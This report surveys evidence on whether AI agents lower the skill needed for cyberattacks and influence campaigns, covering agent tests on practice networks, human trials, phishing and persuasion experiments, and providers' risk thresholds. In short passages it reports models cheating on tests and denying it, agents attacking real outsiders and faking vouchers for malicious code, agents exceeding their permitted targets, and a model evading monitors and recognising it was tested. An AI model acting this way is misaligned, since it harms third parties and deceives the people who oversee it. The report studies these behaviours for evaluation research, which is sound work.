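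The agents' main advantages were that they could list systems methodically and investigate several at once, and that they cost less. One version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the agents raised more false alarms than the humans and had trouble using graphical interfaces. Scaffolds clearly made a large difference, so a model's weak result in a simple scaffold is not good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

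Ten people are too few to represent a profession, and a university network is easier to explore than a bank's because it has to be open to students and visitors. The study measured how well participants found weaknesses, which is what paid testers report, but a criminal would still have to use those weaknesses to steal something valuable. The agents used models from 2025, so AI would probably compare better with humans if the study were repeated now.

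### Agents that cheat, and agents that leave

An agent can also get the right result by cheating, AISI's term for actions outside the scope of the task. If testers miss the cheating, the score will overstate the model's ability. Every model AISI checked in its cyber tests attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit cheating when asked.

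Whether an agent got in by the intended route matters more for judging tests than for judging attackers. A criminal has no reason to care which route the agent used, but a shortcut that came from a fault in the test environment would not exist in a victim's network.

In July 2026 some agents went much further outside their task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two practice networks, with internet access on and the providers' misuse filters off. Agents took such actions in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

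Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders, so this was not a malicious workflow, but it does affect how far one can trust results from the ranges. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Failing such a run does not show that an agent lacks the skill. AISI also could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

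AISI has since decided to restrict internet access on its ranges. The restriction is clearly necessary, but real attackers have internet access, so testers will have to work harder to keep their ranges realistic.

### What an undefended network leaves out

From its tests on practice networks, AISI concludes only that the best models can attack small, weakly defended company networks by themselves once they have access. It says it can't tell whether they would succeed against well-defended ones.

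Detection is the largest gap between these tests and real attacks. An agent on a range can set off alerts without consequence, while a real intruder whom the defenders notice may lose access. If each of 32 steps carried a 5 per cent chance of ending the attack that way, fewer than one attack in five would succeed. The NCSC observed in March that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, and the agents in AgentCyberRange triggered decoys. Evasion was also the only area in which Irregular saw almost no progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion tasks, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra had perfect scores in the other two areas.

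However, many real networks also have nobody monitoring them. A small firm with unpatched servers and no security staff is fairly similar to The Last Ones, and many of the targets criminals attack are firms like this. The test's lack of defenders therefore matters less for judging the risk to these firms than the risk to a government ministry.

Ranges also give the agent access at the start, so they don't test how well it can choose a victim and break in. In AgentCyberRange, the harder part for agents was exploiting websites from outside. Skipping these steps matters less when the attacker starts with a stolen password, as many did in 2026.

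AI agents also struggle with unfamiliar systems. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's account of the NCSC's findings, performance fell sharply in phases for which the models had little training data, and in operations that required managing several processes at once. The reverse-engineering results from September suggest that at least one of these gaps has since closed. But practice networks made of common, modern software don't test how agents handle unfamiliar systems, so an agent that does well on one may still struggle with a hospital's thirty-year-old database.

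The testers also tell the agent what to take, and the run ends when it has taken it. The tests don't include finding a buyer, judging how much a victim can pay or avoiding arrest. In the cases that providers have published, people still did most of that work, and it would still be necessary even if an agent got a perfect score on a practice network.

### Simulated readers

Testing an influence operation is harder because it targets people's opinions, and researchers can't ethically release propaganda on the public to see if it works. Some instead fill a simulated social network with AI agents, a few acting as propagandists and the rest as ordinary users.

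*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulation. In the simplest of several conditions, the propagandist agents shared a goal. In another, they also knew which other accounts were on their side, and in the most organised one they discussed strategy and voted on it. To assess coordination, the researchers measured how densely the accounts were connected, how similar their messages were, whether they amplified one another at the same time, and how quickly a hashtag caught on.

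The agents coordinated more when they were more organised, but telling them who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as having them deliberate and vote. An operator might therefore need to organise a group of AI accounts very little to make them behave like a campaign, which supports one part of the warning about swarms. The hashtag result is less informative because the users who adopted the hashtag were also models.

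Anthropic tests whether its models can run a whole influence campaign, and its two most recent results show how hard such tests are to interpret. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, found that a version without safeguards was far from able to run an operation autonomously. The normal version refused the tasks. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that a version without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation.

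Anthropic called the September result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy to show differences between strong models, and because the targets were simulated. The simulated targets are the more serious problem, since a harder test would not fix it.

Simulated readers differ from real ones in several ways that favour the propagandist. They read every post the software shows them, whereas operators in real cases mostly failed because hardly anybody saw their posts. Simulated readers also lack friends to consult and long-standing party loyalties. If the same model writes the posts and plays the readers, the readers may find the posts unusually convincing, or unusually easy to see through, for reasons that wouldn't apply to human readers.

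How easily a model shifts its opinions also depends on its training. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory measured how far models' opinions shifted when another model tried to persuade them. Training the models to resist persuasion reduced the shift by up to 62 per cent. The same messages in a simulated campaign could therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on which model the researchers used to represent the public.

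## Trials with human participants

To measure uplift directly, researchers have to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. Agent tests and case records don't provide that comparison. For example, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with AI agents doing much of the work. The agents probably account for most of the beginner's success, but some of those companies may have been so badly protected that the beginner could have broken in with free hacking tools, and nobody can rerun the attacks without AI to find out.

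Every person has two possible results on a task, Y₁ with AI and Y₀ without it:

*average uplift = average of (Y₁ − Y₀)*

Researchers can observe how each person does with AI or without it, but not both, because someone who has solved a task can't attempt it fresh. They therefore run randomised controlled trials, in which they decide at random who gets AI. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in skill, motivation and everything else, so the difference between their average results is a fair estimate of uplift.

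Other designs are easier to run but answer different questions. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gave one novice an AI hacking framework and compared the novice's results with those of 29 contestants from the year before. One person can't represent all novices, and this one may have differed from the contestants in much more than access to AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recorded how 41 people worked with an AI assistant during a 24-hour hacking contest. All of them had the assistant, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

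### Designing a trial

The control group should have whatever a real attacker would have without the model, which usually means at least a search engine. But it has become hard to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI safety tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that control participants can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Such use makes uplift look smaller. If AI raises the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, 26 per cent of the control group will succeed and the trial will show an uplift of 24 percentage points instead of 30.

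Researchers can't recruit criminals, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. Several doubted how well such stand-ins and their tasks represent real attacks. Participants' skill at using AI matters as well as their skill at hacking. One interviewee expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

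Two biology trials suggest that the realism of the tasks can completely change the result. Zhang describes one in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. METR (2026) discusses another in which 153 novices spent eight weeks doing laboratory work, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed all three core tasks. The trials also differed in their models and participants, but answering questions well is clearly not the same as getting experiments to work. The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks, which are carried out on computers anyway, though a hacking puzzle still leaves out much of a real intrusion.

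Some problems are specific to AI trials. Participants know whether they have access to AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Providers also update models during a study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was preparing a cybersecurity trial, noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests.

Many trials are also too small to detect moderate effects. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and success rates near 50 per cent, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 20 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level than usual, 0.005, for new causal claims, along with estimates of the effect's size and uncertainty. The stricter level reduces false alarms but makes a small trial more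 likely to miss real uplift. Whether a "not significant" result is reassuring therefore depends on the range of effects the trial leaves possible.

### The RAND trial

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants eight hours to attempt a set of hacking challenges. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half the participants had chatbot access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

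AI did not clearly increase the number of people who completed a whole attack. On the easiest of three attack chains, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. The estimated effects on completing the chains were generally not statistically significant. If novices made up half the sample, only about 39 of them had AI, and a gap of 18 points could be due to chance. The apparent difference in AI's effect between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

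Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so the completion rates provide little information about uplift. They would be about the same whether the AI was useless or helped people get most of the way.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. With such help, an attacker who would otherwise have given up at the start may go on to try other targets.

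Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and comparing only people who finished partly undoes the random assignment. If AI helped some slower people finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true gain in speed could be larger.

Safeguards also affected the result. Half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which is the right comparison for a beginner with an ordinary account. It probably understates what the same beginner could do with an equally capable model that never refused.

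### The same challenges, seven months later

RAND's results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge and intervened only slightly, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

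Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is probably close to the truth, but they did not test it with novices, who might misread the results, stop too early or fail to notice a stuck process. In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target, so not every attempt started from scratch.

The follow-up shows why uplift trials can become less important as agents improve. When a chatbot only gives advice, its value depends heavily on the user, and only a trial with people can measure it. If an agent can complete the task by itself, a novice's uplift is roughly the agent's success rate minus the novice's unaided success rate. Testing agents on practice networks is then a reasonable substitute for a trial, at least for tasks where the user has nothing to add.

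### Penetration testers with an agent

In a more recent trial, people did add something. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 pairs of people, matched mainly on their experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in an identical copy of a company-like network, only part of which was reachable from outside. Experts scored each confirmed finding from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

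| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | – |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The participant with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would be very unlikely by chance. Most of the gap in average scores (78 per cent) came from serious findings rather than trivial ones.

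The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it but did not get into the internal network, while 13 of the 20 people with AI did. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models can achieve more together than either can alone. Their records give this some support. All 20 participants began by handing the agent the whole task, but they then intervened 1,131 times in total, most often to tell it what to do next. Each participant intervened about once every eight and a half minutes. However, the researchers ran the agent alone only once, and even if it had a 30 per cent chance of getting in, a single attempt would fail more often than not.

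Attacking a machine outside the agreed scope (the last row of the table) is a serious mistake for a penetration tester, but a criminal would care less about it. Four participants accounted for 87 per cent of the 505 such actions in the AI group. An attacker with no agreed scope might find more victims this way, but could also attract attention.

Several differences could explain why Yu and colleagues found much clearer uplift than Aguirre and colleagues did. Participants in Yu's trial had a late-2026 agent instead of a 2025 chatbot, and the researchers chose a model that seldom refused. They also gave credit for every finding, whereas completing an attack chain is all or nothing. Everyone in Yu's trial got at least a foothold, so the test could detect improvement at most skill levels.

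### Has AI lowered the skill barrier?

Few randomised trials of AI-assisted hacking have been published. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, and biology was the most common subject. The people who ran three of these studies did not expect to publish them, because of security or commercial concerns. The public evidence may therefore leave out some of the most relevant results.

The published studies do offer some hints that AI helps weaker hackers more than strong ones:

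- In RAND's trial, the estimated uplift was larger for novices, though not reliably so.
- In Yu and colleagues' trial, the highest score of all, 158, went to someone without AI. The best score with AI was 135.
- Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a contest in which 73 per cent of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of 958 human teams. The AI teams' advantage in challenges solved fell from 3.2 times overall to 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent.
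- A human study of reverse engineering, from the French research school EURECOM (2025), found that novices with AI understood programs about as well as experts. It found AI least useful for detecting vulnerabilities, because of false positives.

The contest is weak evidence of uplift because nothing suggests that the organisers assigned teams at random. Teams that set up AI agents for a hacking contest may have been keener or better prepared than the rest. Understanding a program is only one part of attacking it. Together, these studies make it plausible that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, but none compares novices with and without a current AI agent on a realistic attack from start to finish.

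The evidence for Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers is still incomplete, because it consists of case records and tests of agents working alone. Those tests make it likely that agents help novices, at least against weakly defended systems. The RAND trial should not count as evidence that today's novices get little help from AI, because the researchers' own follow-up superseded it.

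Trial results will probably keep arriving after newer models have been released. The biology trial with 153 novices took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the 2025 models had often given those novices wrong advice, and that 2026 models did better. Reanalysing old conversations like this is a cheap way to check whether a trial's result still holds, though it can't show how people would have acted on the better advice.

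### Phishing messages

Phishing is easier to test than intrusion, because researchers can send people harmless messages and count the clicks. In a 2024 experiment, Heiding and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, compared four kinds of email with 101 participants:

| Who wrote the message | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
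| Control: arbitrary phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI with a human in the loop | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues describe the automated messages as 350 per cent better than the control. That comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effect of tailoring a message to its recipient. AI gave no measurable increase in clicks over messages tailored by human experts. Its advantage was that software also researched each target, so a criminal could send tailored messages to many more people without hiring more experts.

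With roughly 25 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that AI equals human experts. The true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The gap between the tailored messages and the control is too large to dismiss because the groups were small. A click also may not lead to a successful intrusion, since the victim may not enter a password and the organisation may have other defences. This may be one reason phishing's share of breaches stayed flat in Verizon's data even as attackers asked AI for help with it.

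In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected phishing with over 90 per cent accuracy and few false alarms. The models available to both attackers and defenders have improved much since 2024, so these figures are now a historical baseline.

### Political persuasion

The largest trials concern political opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, using 19 language models to argue positions on 707 political issues.

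Chatting with a model shifted participants' opinions roughly 40 to 50 per cent more than reading a static message written by the same model. Between a third and two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Further training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference, contrary to a common fear about AI propaganda. The most effective general approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. In the most persuasive set-up, people who initially disagreed moved about 25 points on a 100-point scale.

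More persuasive models were less accurate. In that most persuasive set-up, about 30 per cent of the claims that could be checked were inaccurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the models were equally persuasive whether or not their claims were true, so the falsehoods probably do not explain the greater persuasiveness. A more likely explanation for the link is that a model pushed to produce many supporting claims starts to include false ones. Unlike an honest campaigner, the operator of a covert campaign would have no reason to avoid this trade-off.

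*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature*, tested persuasion in real elections. Participants had short conversations with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The American shifts were probably smaller because voters had firmer opinions of two very familiar candidates.

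These effects were larger than those usually found for political advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. As in the British experiments, the models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* notes that both teams found using facts and evidence mattered more than psychological manipulation.

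### From paid participants to real audiences

Trial participants agreed to take part and were paid to read or converse. Nature Asia (2025) adds that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects may or may not carry over to real politics. A covert campaign must first get people's attention, and most of those that providers have exposed failed to get it.

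As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign targets a million voters and one in a thousand has a serious conversation with its chatbot. If those thousand people move 10 points, the average opinion of the million moves by 0.01 points. If a third of the effect remains after a month, the shift is then about 0.003 points. An operator would gain more by reaching three times as many people than by making the chatbot twice as persuasive.

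The trials can't show whether an AI posing as a human would be more or less persuasive, because the participants knew they were talking to a machine. People may be on their guard with a machine, so a convincing fake person might persuade them more. But they may also expect a chatbot to be well informed, and would have less reason to believe a stranger on social media who recited statistics.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two studies, Argyle sees an extensive threat of misinformation in their results. That concern seems more justified for chatbots that people already consult about politics than for networks of fake accounts, because a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. Among covert operations, the closest match is private deception. The MEK-linked network, for example, did not have to build an audience to talk to an activist's contacts.

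## How providers test models for uplift before release

Trials with people are slow, so providers seldom have one for the model they are about to launch. Instead, they estimate uplift mainly from tests of the model itself. Most describe how the model could cause severe harm, choose tests that serve as proxies for that harm, get the model to perform as well as it can, and compare the result with a threshold. They then decide what safeguards the model needs and publish a summary, usually in a system card.

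Zhang describes the policies behind this procedure as nested if-then commitments, under which a company has to take certain measures if a model crosses a threshold. Many companies adopted such policies after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and nearly all the policies include a threshold for cyberattacks.

### Choosing the harm and the tests

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asked whether the model would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

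The main choice at this step is how severe a harm must be for a company to plan for it. A company that plans only for catastrophes will test for abilities that most attackers don't need. The intruders in Anthropic's 2026 cases mostly used stolen passwords and familiar weaknesses, with models much less capable than the company's strongest. Thousands of such thefts could do as much harm as one catastrophe, but none of OpenAI's three scenarios covers them.

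Providers then choose between automated tests, expert attacks on the model, and uplift trials. Zhang points out that each method makes different assumptions about the attacker. If an expert gets a dangerous result from a model, that does not show that a novice could, and an automated test may not involve a person at all.

Tests can also have faults that nobody notices until a strong model takes them. OpenAI found that the public grading software for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 flaws in browser software, could not reliably trace a crash to its cause, which limited the score any model could get. A fault in one of OpenAI's biology tests instead helped some versions of the model, because a badly named variable let them infer how many answers were correct.

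### Getting the model to do its best

Testers want to know what a model could do for a determined attacker, so they have to draw out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. The most common error is to stop too early and conclude from the model's poor attempts that it can't do the task.

Safeguards make the largest difference to test results. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write demonstration exploits with its ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent with the looser settings for approved defenders. Testing only the ordinary version would have shown how often the model refuses, but very little about how well it writes exploits.

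A model's score also depends on its scaffold. For attacks on real software, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the score from the best-performing scaffold. Further training can also raise scores. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Astra itself had scored 42.4 per cent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Attackers can't retrain a closed model this way, but they can retrain an open-weight one, so its developer should test a retrained version before releasing the original.

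A newer problem is that a model may deliberately underperform on a test. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without the monitors noticing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing OpenAI's summary, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Neither finding is evidence that a model has hidden any hacking ability, but both make low scores harder to trust.

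A high score is therefore better evidence that a model is dangerous than a low score is that it is safe. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Three kinds of threshold

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a policy for severe risks, but they treat cyberattacks differently:

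| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, as of early 2026 |
| Cyber threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No formal threshold; Anthropic compares the model with earlier ones |
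| What crossing it triggers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A response plan, and a review of the safety case before release | Stronger safeguards for more capable models |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

The providers base these thresholds on different things. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do, regardless of what else is available, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model adds. Anthropic compares a new model with its own previous models. For example, it judged Claude Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

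If a rival has already released an open-weight model that can break into well-protected systems, a new model with the same ability would still be Critical under OpenAI's wording. But it might add little harm and so stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the definition of uplift, but several companies could each use the others' models as the baseline, and all of them could release dangerous models without any one adding much harm.

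Comparing a new model with earlier ones avoids arguments about wording, and it still works after a model has passed every fixed test. But it shows only that one model needs more protection than another. The company still has to decide how much protection was enough for the earlier model.

A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized OpenAI's High threshold for cyber as vague and said the Critical one seemed "extremely high". Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI rated one of its models Critical. The commentary also warned that a threshold based on automation might miss AI that could greatly help human attackers before it automated their work.

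### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and it released Astra two days later.

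Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Critical rating required the company to sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not it planned to release the model, but did not forbid release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Its leadership then decided, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, that they were sufficient.

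Astra broke into fully protected targets in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's, so the evidence for the rating was strong but not conclusive. The threshold requires success against "many" such systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from a few. It was right to do so, because waiting until a model had broken into many critical systems would have delayed the safeguards for little benefit.

The larger weakness is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran many of the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to profit from the release. Its use of the Critical rating is more credible because the rating brings costs and delays, although it also advertises the model as powerful. Judging the safeguards to be good enough brings neither, so that decision most needs outside checks.

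On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its framework to cover training as well as release. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, the framework's highest level. The framework's labels can therefore no longer distinguish a model that barely qualifies as Critical from one that is far more dangerous.

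### What the system cards report

OpenAI's published numbers show large gains within a few months, including on tests with no partial credit:

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, 2025 | GPT-5: 27% (August) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 76% (November) |
| ExploitGym: 869 known flaws to turn into working exploits | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets like the software OpenAI uses to contain and connect its systems | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 | GPT-6 Astra: 10 |
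| Exploits for known Linux flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 |

The first row comes from Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI has since retired those puzzles as saturated, meaning they are so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

ExploitGym is stricter than many earlier tests. The model has to run code of its choice on the target, and a second AI checks that it used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut. Tests also differ in how much help they provide. ExploitGym gives the model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it does not measure how well a model finds flaws. All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench were previously unknown, so the model could not have memorised how to exploit those.

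In its September 2026 card, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models so far for cyber tasks. It reported that they matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal tests, and that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitGym. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores on the same test may not be comparable, because each company chooses its own scaffold and effort limits.

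Outside testers help check the companies' results, but they often have little time. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version, tested without its outer layer of safeguards, rarely refused requests to help evade screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. This finding is about biology, but it shows why testers need access early enough for the company to change the model.

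The last step is publication, where providers must balance sharing evidence against safety. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked, because many users might not have installed the fixes. It also keeps a fuller report on its safeguards internal. Both choices make sense, but readers cannot check how well protected the targets were or whether the safeguards are sufficient, which are two of the most important judgements.

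### When a model passes every test

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score sets only a lower limit on its ability. Providers have tried several ways to address this.

One option when a test becomes too easy is to refresh it, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. The new version has only 20 flaws, all in the same browser software, so it may soon become too easy as well. Models can quickly break into even a practice network designed to be secure. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one with no planted route in, which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on all 12 attempts. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that nobody was defending the network.

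Providers can also set tasks with no known answer, such as finding a new flaw in current software. Models cannot easily reach the maximum score on these tasks, and a success is convincing because the model could not have copied the answer. A failure is less informative, since the software may contain no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed.

A provider can also stop trying to prove that a model is below the threshold. In December 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach its High level. The "cannot rule out" standard of August 2026 applied the same principle to the Critical level. Anthropic had a similar problem with weapons of mass destruction. In February 2026, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop them, and it warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon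 be impossible.

This approach is the most reasonable of the three for a company that can't measure the upper limit of a model's abilities. But it may place unwarranted restrictions on legitimate users, including defenders. It also makes tests of ability less important, because the decision to release depends mainly on whether the safeguards work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every problem Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, so the company relied more on tests on real software.

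In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, tested earlier, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Most did not yet have a patch, so the company published few details, and outsiders could check only a small part of the claim.

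Anthropic later wrote that models of this class had reached a level where they "present significant risks". It offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and companies that provide critical software. Its policy had no formal cyber threshold, so the company based this decision on its judgment of how far the model exceeded its predecessors.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

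A model's ability to exploit flaws is easier to measure than its ability to find them. In a test of exploitation, the tester supplies the flaw, and the exploit either works or does not. The number of flaws a model finds depends heavily on how much code it searches, how much computing power it uses and how many people check the results. To show that a new model is better at finding flaws, a company would have to give an older model the same code and budget. Such comparisons can make a discovery look less impressive. When Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that the newer model found.

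The jump in exploitation probably matters more than flaw discovery for judging malicious use, because attackers can work from flaws that vendors have already patched, as exploit_agent did. A model that turns known flaws into reliable exploits would help attackers even if it never found a new flaw, though it would help less with intrusions that begin with a stolen password.

Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on AISI's practice network and, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, did slightly better on separate expert tasks. AISI attributed these abilities to general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The jump therefore seems to have been part of a faster trend across the industry. This limits what a single company can achieve by holding a model back, though even a few weeks could help defenders who use the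 time to fix flaws.

### Why persuasion gets different treatment

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. A model reached the Critical level if it could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that under the new version, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, explained that persuasion risks did not meet its criteria. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He accepted that many of the problems call for a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

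Large trials of political persuasion showed that persuasion can be measured. It is harder to argue that the harm is severe and immediate, because most exposed influence operations had small audiences. The old Critical threshold, getting almost anyone to act against their own interest, was also far beyond the published results, which show changes in some people's opinions.

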